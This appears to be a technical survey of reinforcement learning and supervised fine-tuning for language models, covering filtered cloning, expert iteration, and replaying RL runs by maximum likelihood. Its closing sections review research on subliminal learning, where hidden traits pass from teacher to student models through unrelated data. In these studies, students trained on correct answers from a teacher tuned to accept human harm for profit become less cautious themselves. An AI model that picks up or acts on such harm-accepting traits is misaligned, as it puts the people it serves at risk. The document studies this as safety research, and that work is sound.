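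Negative rewards are harmless on average for a single step on fresh data, because scoring responses +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 only doubles the expected gradient. On saved data, the learner can keep reducing the log probability of a bad response without limit, which makes negative rewards dangerous. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the resulting failure of the model as catastrophic. Dropping the negative examples puts an upper limit on the objective, but it also keeps the policy closer to the one that generated the data, so the model improves less before it needs new samples.

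Subtracting a baseline equal to the average reward of a group of $N$ samples scales the expected gradient by $(N-1)/N$ without changing its direction. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that in MaxRL, the weights after this subtraction are $(1-p)/p$ for a correct response and −1 for an incorrect one, where $p$ is the group's success rate. The update on any one batch therefore includes steps away from incorrect responses, which filtered cloning never takes. If every response in a group is correct, the weights are all zero and the group adds nothing to the update, while filtered cloning trains on every response.

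### Ordinary fine-tuning as a policy gradient

Kim and Barke's formula applies to any source of responses, including a person. If the person always writes the same reference answer $y^*$, the effective reward is $1/\pi(y^*\mid x)$ for reproducing that answer exactly and 0 for anything else. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derive this directly:

$$\nabla\log\pi(y^*\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

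The symbol $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ is 1 when the two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), concludes from this that SFT is a special case of reinforcement learning.

Wu and colleagues are more careful and call the formula "solely" a theoretical lens. Multiplying and dividing by $\pi$ can turn any average into one over the policy's own responses. The resulting reward changes whenever the policy does, so it does not define a fixed decision problem. A learner also could not use the formula in practice. If the model gives the reference answer probability $10^{-30}$, it would need about $10^{30}$ attempts to earn its first reward. In SFT, the person who wrote the answer has already done that exploration.

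Wu and colleagues attribute excessively large gradients on improbable answers to the factor $1/\pi$. This is doubtful, because the factor exactly cancels the rarity of those answers. The cloning gradient on a token's own logit is 1 minus the token's probability, so it never exceeds 1. It is 0.999 for a token with probability 0.001 and 0.5 for a token with probability 0.5. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by its probability, which changes these gradients to about 0.001 and 0.25, so very unlikely tokens have little effect on training.

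DFT often works well. After training on 100,000 worked solutions, a small mathematics model averaged 31.6% on five benchmarks with DFT, compared with 18.0% with SFT and 15.9% before training. Results on medical questions were mixed. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) found that training a Llama model on 10,000 examples with DFT lowered its accuracy from 31.4% to 29.2%, while SFT raised it to 33.4%. With 100,000 examples, DFT reached 38.1% and SFT 35.7%. They attribute the 10,000-example drop to drift away from the starting model, and adding a KL penalty against drift raised that result to 42.0%. Another possible cause is that DFT hardly trains on improbable tokens, which are the tokens that make up unfamiliar medical facts.

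### A floor under the success rate

Filtered cloning on older responses no longer follows the policy gradient, but it is still related to the expected return. Qin and Springenberg (2025) adapt an argument from earlier work on reward-weighted learning in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*. Let $\mu$ be the policy that generated the responses, and let $u = \pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$ be the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy $\pi$ to its probability under $\mu$.

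1. The new policy's expected return is an average over the old responses, with each reward multiplied by the ratio: $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\mu[r\,u]$. This assumes that $\mu$ can write everything $\pi$ can.
2. Every positive number satisfies $u \ge 1+\log u$, with equality only at $u=1$.
3. If no reward is negative, substituting this inequality gives

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[r\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[r\,(1-\log\mu(y\mid x))\big]$$

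With rewards of 0 or 1, the first term is the filtered-cloning objective times the success rate of the old policy, $\mu$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, so filtered cloning raises a lower bound on the new policy's success rate. At the start of training, when $\pi=\mu$, the bound equals the success rate and has the same gradient. Any policy that raises the bound above this level must be better than $\mu$, at least on average over the prompts and with enough data.

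This conclusion depends on the second term, which Qin and Springenberg leave out of their final formula, as do Zhu and colleagues when they restate the result. Without it, the right-hand side can never exceed zero, so the inequality holds for every policy and guarantees nothing. Omitting the term does not change the gradient.

In the three-response example, the old policy gives the correct response a probability of 0.2, and the floor is $0.2\,(1+\log(\pi/0.2))$.

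| New probability of the correct response | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The lower bound loosens as the new policy moves away from the old one. At a probability of 0.8, it rises only a quarter as fast as the true success rate, so the cloning objective understates the value of further improvement.

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving more weight to saved responses to which a recent copy of the policy assigns a higher probability than $\mu$ did. They limit these weights to control the noise. A language model trained this way scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, better than a model trained with ordinary SFT on the same data. The other remedy is to collect new responses, which makes the bound equal to the success rate again.

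### Sampling, filtering and cloning in rounds

*Expert iteration* uses that second remedy. In each round, the model writes several responses to every prompt, a checker discards the incorrect ones, and the model trains on the rest. The filtered responses act as demonstrations from an expert slightly better than the model.

Another of Qin and Springenberg's examples shows why more than one round helps. A machine has two levers. The right lever always pays 1, and the left pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. A policy that pulls each lever half the time wins 75% of the time, and two thirds of its wins come from the right lever. A perfect clone of those wins therefore pulls the right lever two thirds of the time and wins 83% of the time. More training on the same data would not improve it. A second round, which clones the new policy's wins, raises the share of right pulls to four fifths, and a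 third raises it to eight ninths. Each round doubles the odds of pulling the right lever.

Several well-known methods for language models follow this pattern. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022) adds a step in which the model writes a rationale for the known answer to each problem it got wrong. ReST and ReST-EM repeat the basic loop, which Qin and Springenberg interpret as raising a lower bound, resetting it and raising it again. *CUA-Master* (2026) trains agents that operate a computer. It restarts from the same base model in every round, trains on all the verified episodes so far, and finishes with reinforcement learning to get past a plateau.

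The basic loop cannot learn from a prompt the model never answers correctly unless it adds a step like STaR's, which uses the known answer. Davis and Recht point out that reinforcement learning from right-or-wrong rewards has the same limit.

The methods differ mainly in how often they collect new responses. Expert iteration with pooled responses is REINFORCE without a baseline if it takes one gradient step per round of collection, and is closer to cloning a fixed dataset if it takes thousands. Chaudhry compared several numbers of steps per round, using a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 73 counting problems that the model could sometimes solve.

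| Method | Times it sampled from an updated or starting policy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 67.3% |
| Filtered cloning, one round | 1 | 66.9% |
| Filtered cloning, three rounds | 3 | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 300 | 77.8% |

Three rounds closed about 30% of the gap between one round and GRPO. The rest may not be due to old data, because GRPO also learns from incorrect responses and weights the prompts differently. GRPO also had more samples in this comparison, but it led by eight to nine points on two other sets of prompts where the sample counts were equal. GRPO mostly made the model more reliable. Given 64 attempts per problem, the untrained model already solved 98% of a 100-problem sample, slightly more than the GRPO models did.

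Other experiments give conflicting evidence on whether training needs incorrect responses. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that RAFT, which trains only on correct responses, matched or beat more complicated methods, including the policy-gradient algorithm PPO. *Aletheia* (2026) used RAFT to train models that judge code, with new samples after every gradient step, and found it unstable. The paper attributes the instability to overfitting on easy prompts and to the lack of negative examples. When every gradient step uses new samples, RAFT's expected update is the same as REINFORCE's. Negative examples can then help only by reducing noise or by changing the weight each prompt receives, which may be why their value varies so much between experiments.

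### Learning from what users keep

Corrêa and colleagues studied what happens if the public filters a model's training data. People tend to share a model's output online when it works, and developers train the next model on text from the web. To simulate this, the researchers gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,000 planning puzzles in each of three domains. They used a program to discard the invalid plans, then trained the next generation on the valid plans from all generations so far. The table shows the number of puzzles solved, averaged over three runs, and the number solved in all three.

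| Domain | Starting model | Generation 1 | Generation 5 | Solved in all three runs, start and generation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (restacking blocks) | 52.0 | 109.6 | 154.0 | 5 and 38 |
| Rovers (planning Mars missions) | 41.0 | 131.0 | 205.6 | 1 and 105 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 32.6 | 58.0 | 96.6 | 9 and 60 |

Later generations also found longer plans. In Blocksworld, most of the starting model's plans had up to 20 steps, while many of the fifth generation's had up to 35. The amount of reasoning text changed little.

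The researchers tested each generation on the same puzzles that supplied its training data, so the gains may be smaller on new puzzles. But memorisation is unlikely to explain all of the gains, because the fifth Blocksworld generation solved only 154 puzzles after training on solutions to 356.

Without the filter, the fifth generation solved 79.3 Blocksworld puzzles after training on 4,017 responses. This is about half the filtered result but still better than the starting model's 52.0, even though cloning a model's own fresh samples should teach it nothing on average. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that the model became more reliable at following instructions and using the puzzle language. The sampling temperature of 0.6 could explain this. It makes probable tokens more common in the responses than in the model's own distribution, so cloning the responses makes the model more consistent.

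Corrêa and colleagues present their procedure as a special case of REINFORCE, but it matches only approximately. They train each generation for two passes over data that include older models' responses, which introduces the ratio $q/\pi$. They also keep only the shortest valid plan for each puzzle, so the procedure rewards short plans as well as correct ones and gives every solved puzzle the same weight.

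Selection by users acts as a reward even if the match is not exact. Nobody writes this reward down, and Corrêa and colleagues warn that it could conflict with a model's safety training. Small preferences could also build up. If users shared one kind of answer 10% more often than another, and each generation copied the shared text perfectly, the odds of the preferred kind would grow by a factor of 2.6 in ten generations.

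## Can supervised training retrace a whole reinforcement-learning run?

A model that clones its own fresh responses, without filtering out the wrong ones, learns nothing on average. It can still learn a lot from the unfiltered responses of a model slightly ahead of it, and a reinforcement-learning run produces a long series of such models. Sheng and colleagues saved the responses from several runs and trained a new copy of the starting model on them, batch by batch and without rewards. In their main experiments, the copy reproduced the run's whole learning curve to within about one percentage point.

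### One supervised step per batch

The main run trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 53,000 mathematics problems. It used MaxRL, an algorithm that gives extra weight to hard prompts. At each of 1,000 steps, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 256 problems, a checker graded them, and the algorithm updated the model. A separate run trained the same base model on Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie.

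Maximum likelihood replay then works as follows:

1. Start again from the original base model.
2. Take the first saved batch of 4,096 responses and make one gradient step that lowers the log loss on all of them, including the incorrect ones.
3. Do the same with every later batch, in the order in which the online model wrote them.

The table shows the gap in pass@k between the replayed student and the online model, in percentage points, averaged over k from 1 to 32. The whole-curve figures are also averaged over checkpoints 100 steps apart. The base-model columns give the gap for the base model with no further training.

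| Benchmark | Replay, whole curve | Base model, whole curve | Replay, final | Base model, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 7.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.4 | 4.3 | 0.4 | 5.9 |
| Knights and Knaves | 0.6 | 49.0 | 0.3 | 71.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 4.2 |

Knights and Knaves provides the strongest evidence. The online model's first-attempt accuracy on these puzzles rose from 2.1% to 69.7%, and the student's accuracy stayed close to it throughout, with small gaps late in training on some of the larger puzzles. AIME provides much weaker evidence, because it has only 30 problems and even an untrained model would have differed from the online model by only 2.5 points on average.

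Replay also matched the final results of a 4-billion-parameter model to within 1.3 points on three benchmarks. It recovered the final results of runs with GRPO and RLOO, a similar algorithm, so the effect does not depend on MaxRL.

### Why the student stays close behind

Let $\pi_t$ be the online policy at step $t$. Lowering the student's log loss on a batch generated by $\pi_t$ reduces the KL divergence from $\pi_t$ to the student, so a perfect fit would make the student identical to $\pi_t$. By then the online model has become $\pi_{t+1}$, which leaves the student one step behind.

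Cloning the first batch doesn't change the student on average, because the student is identical to the model that wrote it. Suppose the first online update raises the success rate on a problem from 20% to 21%. The second batch then contains slightly more correct responses than the student would write, and cloning it pulls the student towards 21%. The student doesn't need the rewards because they have already changed how often each response appears. The batches need to include the incorrect responses too, because cloning only the correct ones would pull the student towards 100% and away from the original run's learning curve.

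However, one gradient step is far from a perfect fit, so this argument doesn't fully explain why the student tracks the online model so closely. With a single problem, plain gradient steps and the same learning rate for both models, the student would fail about twice as often as the online model late in a MaxRL run. The real student did much better. One likely reason is that replay used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales gradients, so small gradients can still produce sizeable steps. Generalisation must also help, because each mathematics problem came up only about five times in 1,000 steps and the student had to follow the online model on problems it had not seen recently.

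### Why replaying the original updates fails

A more obvious way to retrace a run is to save the rewards as well and repeat the original policy-gradient updates. This would reproduce the run perfectly if the computers did exactly the same arithmetic both times, but in practice small numerical differences arise. When Sheng and colleagues replayed the MaxRL updates, these differences caused accuracy on MATH-500 to fall to almost zero by step 100, after an initial rise. Weighting each token by the ratio of the student's probability to the online model's, capped at 2, delayed the failure. The student followed the online curve until about step 600, then dropped sharply and only partly recovered.

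Their explanation concerns the baseline. Let $p$ be the online policy's success rate on a prompt, $\hat\pi$ the student, and $\pi_t^{+}$ the online policy's distribution over correct responses only. With $p$ as the baseline, and leaving out the prompt weight, the replayed update moves the student uphill on

$$p\,\Big[-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t^{+}\,\Vert\,\hat\pi)\;+\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\Vert\,\hat\pi)\Big]$$

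The first term makes successful responses more likely under the student. The second term, which comes from the baseline, moves the student away from the policy that wrote the responses. It has no effect while the two policies agree, but once they differ it can increase the divergence between them. Maximum likelihood replay reduces that divergence.

A simple test of this account uses a prompt with one right answer and one wrong answer. The student has one adjustable logit and gives the right answer with probability $q$. The pull on that logit is $p(1-q)$ and the push is $-p(p-q)$, which add up to $p(1-p)$. The likelihood update is $p-q$. The table uses $p = 0.6$.

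| Student's success rate $q$ | Pull | Push | Replayed update | Likelihood update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.24 | −0.10 |

The replayed update is 0.24 whatever the student's logit is, the same as the online model's own update, so the gap between their logits stays constant. Likelihood replay closes the gap, whether the student's logit is above or below the online model's. Random errors in the replayed updates would accumulate because nothing removes them, but only slowly. After 100 steps, independent errors typically add up to ten times a single one.

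A gap can feed on itself when several responses share parameters. Suppose half of the online model's responses begin with a fatal mistake and the rest succeed. After the mistake, the model writes either "so" or "thus", which makes no difference to the reward. All of these responses earn 0, which is 0.5 below the baseline, so replay pushes down whichever word the online model wrote. If both models write "so" equally often, the pushes cancel. If the online model writes it 60% of the time and the student 50%, the expected update to the logit for "so" is

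$$0.5 \times (-0.5) \times (0.6-0.5) = -0.025$$

The student already writes "so" too rarely, and the update makes it rarer still. The next update is then larger. In a real network, the same weights produce every word, so the damage can spread to responses that would have been correct.

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, give a general version of this analysis. They studied ordinary online training, where the software that generates responses and the software that computes gradients often give slightly different probabilities. At each position in the text, the expected update is the sum of two parts:

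- *drift*, which is the average reward after subtracting the baseline, multiplied by the average cloning gradient
- *signal*, which is the covariance between the reward and the cloning gradient, and so depends on which tokens led to success

Drift is zero when the learner wrote the text. In the example with "so" and "thus", the entire update is drift. Score centering removes drift by subtracting the average cloning gradient at each position.

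Score centering would stop the gap in that example from growing, but it would not bring the student back to 60%. That may be why it gave only limited help with replay. Sheng and colleagues tried it on SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model, using GSM8K's school-level problems. Score centering reduced the drift, but the student eventually fell behind the online model even when they added the probability ratios.

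Marek and Ryabinin also found that the safest rewards depend on whether the data are fixed. They deliberately altered the weights of the model that generated the responses. On a fixed dataset, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0, which amounts to filtered cloning. When they kept updating the generating model with the learner's new weights, those rewards made training the least stable. The learner was then imitating a distorted copy of itself, and each update carried the distortion into the next copy. Maximum likelihood replay avoids this feedback because its saved data don't change as the learner does.

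Policy-gradient replay did work in one of Sheng and colleagues' experiments. They used MaxRL to train ResNet-50, an image classifier, by having it guess the labels of ImageNet pictures. Replaying the original updates came within 0.6 points of the online model for every k up to 1,024. Maximum likelihood replay did worse, with 56% accuracy against 60% online, though it came within one point for k of 16 or more. A label is a single action, so there is no later text where an early mistake could widen the gap. The classifier also made 1,024 guesses per image, which made the updates much less noisy and may also have helped.

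### The same batches in a different order

Sheng and colleagues trained three students on the same 1,000 batches, one in chronological order, one in shuffled order and one in reversed order, with each student seeing every response once. If the students were only collecting correct solutions from the archive, the order of the batches would hardly matter.

The reversed student started with the online model's last and best responses. In the first 100 updates, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 57% to 70%, close to the online model's final level. It then cloned earlier and earlier batches, and its accuracy fell back to about 57%. The shuffled student levelled off below the online model. On all four benchmarks in this test, the chronological student finished closest to the online model and the reversed student finished furthest away.

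These results fit the theory well. A student that fitted each batch perfectly would end up as the base model if the batches came in reverse order, and as the policy from a random stage of the run if they were shuffled. The student imitates whichever policy generated the current batch, even when that means losing abilities it has just acquired.

### How much of the archive is necessary?

The reversed student's fast start suggests that a developer who wants only the final performance can skip most of the run's data. Sheng and colleagues trained the base model repeatedly on the last batch alone, which contained 0.1% of the run's responses. After 200 updates for mathematics and 500 for the puzzles, the student scored within one percentage point of the online model on MATH-500, AIME 2025 and Knights and Knaves.

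Some tasks did not need even the whole last batch. On MATH-500, training on 16 randomly chosen responses out of the 4,096 brought the student within 3.3 points of its full-batch result, and about 2,048 closed the gap. On Minerva, another mathematics benchmark, 64 were enough to match the full batch. Longer training did not make up for too few responses and sometimes made the student worse.

Training on the 16 responses raised the student's accuracy on MATH-500 from about 57% to 68%, three quarters of the full gain. The model trained only on logic puzzles also reached 67.4%, so most of the improvement seems to come from a general habit, such as reasoning more carefully or presenting the answer properly, rather than from new mathematics. Such habits are probably easy to pass on. The puzzles are a better test of the method, since the base model solved almost none of them at the first attempt.

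In two other settings, a single batch was not enough. For SmolLM2 on GSM8K, the final gap was 22.6 points without training, 5.2 after training on the last batch, 3.0 after the last five and 0.9 after the last 50. In a maze task, the online model succeeded 25.2% of the time, while students reached 15.7% after training on the last batch and 24.7% after the last ten. Replaying the whole maze run, with each batch used eight times before moving to the next, reached 23.8%.

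Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into discovering a better distribution of responses, and much less into learning from it. Chen, Gao and Wu (2025) had already suggested something similar in *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning*. Their "re-distillation" fine-tunes the original model on a small number of responses from the policy trained by reinforcement learning. Sheng and colleagues report that fine-tuning on a small set of correct responses recovered much of the reinforcement-learning policy's performance, including when the responses were taken from those saved during training.

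### Smaller students and several teachers

Training a new network to copy a reinforcement learner is a much older idea. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) started with teacher networks that had learned Atari games by estimating the future reward of each action. The researchers saved the game screens with these estimates, then trained a new network by supervised learning to match the teacher's preferences among actions.

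In Rusu and colleagues' experiments on ten games, students with a quarter of the teacher's parameters scored higher than their teachers on average. Students with a fifteenth of the parameters did about as well, and students with 4% reached 84% of the teachers' scores. Small networks trained directly by reinforcement learning did considerably worse in earlier work, so finding the policy apparently took a larger network than representing it. Rusu and colleagues also used the method to follow a policy while it was still learning. This anticipates replay, although their students saw the estimated value of every action, not just the action taken.

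Sheng and colleagues also trained a smaller student model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on the saved responses of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. On MATH-500 and Minerva, it did about as well as a student trained on fresh responses from the finished teacher, even when it used only the last batch of saved responses. On two harder sets of competition problems, however, using only the last batch gave worse results when the student had many attempts per problem.

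One student can also learn from several runs. Rusu and colleagues trained a single, larger network on ten games, and it reached 89.3% of the separate teachers' scores. Sheng and colleagues combined their mathematics and logic models by training one student alternately on the final batches of the two runs. The table compares this student's first-attempt accuracy, in percent, with that of two methods for merging the models' weights.

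| Model | MATH-500 | Knights and Knaves |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 70.8 | 3.4 |
| Logic specialist | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Average of the two models' weights | 70.1 | 30.2 |
| TIES, a more selective merging method | 71.2 | 64.1 |
| Replay of both final batches | 70.8 | 68.3 |

### What each kind of recovery requires

Retracing the whole learning curve is more demanding than recovering the final performance. The experiments support these conditions:

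| | Whole learning curve | Final performance only |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | The online run's own starting model, in every test | Can be a different model if it can represent the final policy well enough |
| Saved responses | Every batch, with incorrect responses included | The last batch, or the last 10 to 50 in harder cases |
| Order | Chronological | Earlier batches are unnecessary |
| Updates | One per batch for the Qwen models | Several hundred on the same few batches |
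| Rewards | None | None |

The theory also requires the online policy to change slowly enough for the student to track it, and each batch to be large enough to reveal the change. Nobody has tested these two conditions separately. The student must also be able to represent the policies it imitates, as in other cases where cloning works well.

Two models with matching scores may still differ. Sheng and colleagues found that the student and the online model gave similar probabilities to responses on GSM8K, but they did not compare the models' weights. They also tested general knowledge, but not traits such as honesty or willingness to cause harm. Their largest model had 4 billion parameters, and none of their language tasks required the model to act over many turns and respond to an environment. Replay also doesn't save the compute used in the original run, which has to happen before there is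 an archive to clone.

### Using old rollouts to improve the final model

*ROSS* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger model and agent tasks, but it has a different aim. It uses old rollouts to make the finished model better than it was at the end of its reinforcement-learning run. The model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token.

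They first looked at 98 hard problems that the model had solved at some point during training. The finished model solved them only 37.7% of the time on the first attempt, but 99% within 32 attempts. The old solutions were about as probable under the finished model as its own new responses, so training on them seemed unlikely to disturb its other abilities.

ROSS keeps only successful rollouts and has another language model, GLM-5.2, mark the useful passages. The student reads each rollout in full but trains only on the marked parts. If a solution contains a mistake and then a correction, the student can learn to write the correction without learning to make the mistake. The table shows scores in percent.

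| Setting | Finished model | Cloning all successful rollouts | ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average | 75.2 | 76.0 | 77.0 |
| Programming, average | 42.1 | 40.8 | 44.2 |
| On-policy distillation from several teachers, average | 58.4 | 57.7 | 62.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (agent fixing software bugs) | 64.2 | 65.2 | 68.4 |

Cloning every successful rollout made the model slightly worse in two settings. The order experiment suggests that this is partly because responses from early in a run pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour. Mistakes and detours within successful rollouts also seem to contribute. When the researchers kept the same rollouts but trained on all of the model's text, the average in the distillation setting fell from 62.2% to 58.5%.

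Starting from the base model worked just as well as starting from the finished one, with mathematics averages of 77.1% and 77.0% and programming benchmark scores of 61.3% and 61.1%. Final performance can therefore be recovered in a much larger model too, but this method also used GLM-5.2's assessments of which passages were worth learning, which maximum likelihood replay does not have. The researchers didn't report a base-model start for the agent task, and the gain there is less certain, since the standard error of a difference between two independent results on 500 tasks is about three points.

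### Do unmeasured traits travel with the rollouts?

A reinforcement-learning run can change a model in ways that benchmarks do not detect. Those changes might pass to a student trained on the model's rollouts, even if no individual rollout shows them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a similar effect, which they called *subliminal learning*. They instructed a model to love a particular animal, had it continue sequences of numbers, and kept only the outputs that contained nothing but numbers. After training on those outputs, a copy of the original model named the animal as its favourite more often than before.

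They also proved a theorem that makes this less mysterious. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs on some text respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs on that text then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction $J^{\top}J\Delta$, and

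$$\Delta^{\top}\big(J^{\top}J\Delta\big) = \lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change $\Delta$, and it moves partly in the same direction whenever $\Delta$ affects the text. If $\Delta$ was a gradient step that strengthened some trait, the student's step strengthens that trait too, whatever the text is about.

The proof covers one small step from shared weights. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it does not guarantee the same result over a whole training run, especially once the teacher has moved far from those weights. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training with a small network that had ten outputs for recognising digits and three outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same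 weights and learned only to match the three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. It still recognised 55% of digits, where guessing would give 10%. The student's updates pointed only very slightly in the direction that improved digit recognition, but removing that component from each update reduced accuracy to 10%.

The evidence from language models is less consistent. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves. The effect was strongest for additions of medium size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as training, but in only 13% without them, compared with 9% before training.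 *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters when training changed all the weights.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model. They found that shared starting weights help greatly but are not essential. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more than any control student did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the original training data both differed, 19% of students did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

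Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, studied a setting closer to a reasoning model's rollouts than animal preferences and number sequences are. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the original to risk human harm for the sake of a goal, and one less willing. Both versions then answered the same ordinary science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. They used these answers to train students that started from different base models, then tested the students on workplace scenarios in which the profitable choice could hurt people.

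| Student | Avoided harm, cautious teacher | Avoided harm, harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% |

The gap came partly from the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have written different words. Leaving those tokens out of the loss reduced the gap by 29% for Qwen and 59% for Granite. The reduction was smaller with a teacher from the Mistral family, and leaving the tokens out did not consistently change how often students complied with harmful requests.

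A student may also learn something different from the trait its teacher had. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), students picked up the topic of cats but not their teacher's attitude towards them. Students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers, compared with 42% for students of a teacher that loved cats and 8% for the original model.

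None of these experiments replayed a reinforcement-learning run, so it is still unknown whether unmeasured traits survive replay. There is good reason to expect that some would, because the student starts from the same weights as the online model and stays close to it throughout. The theorem applies best under these conditions, and Tang and colleagues found the strongest transfer under them. Tang and Yen's results also suggest that discarding incorrect responses would not remove such traits.

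Switching to another form of distillation may not help either. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained students on harmless prompts with a teacher that gave harmful advice in other contexts. The students became misaligned under SFT, and more so under on-policy distillation, where they never trained on the teacher's text. Further training on good responses from almost any single topic and type of task restored their alignment. Tang and Yen's students were harder to correct. Supervised safety training made them less cautious, while preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, made them more cautious. Even then, students of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm less often than students of the unmodified model.
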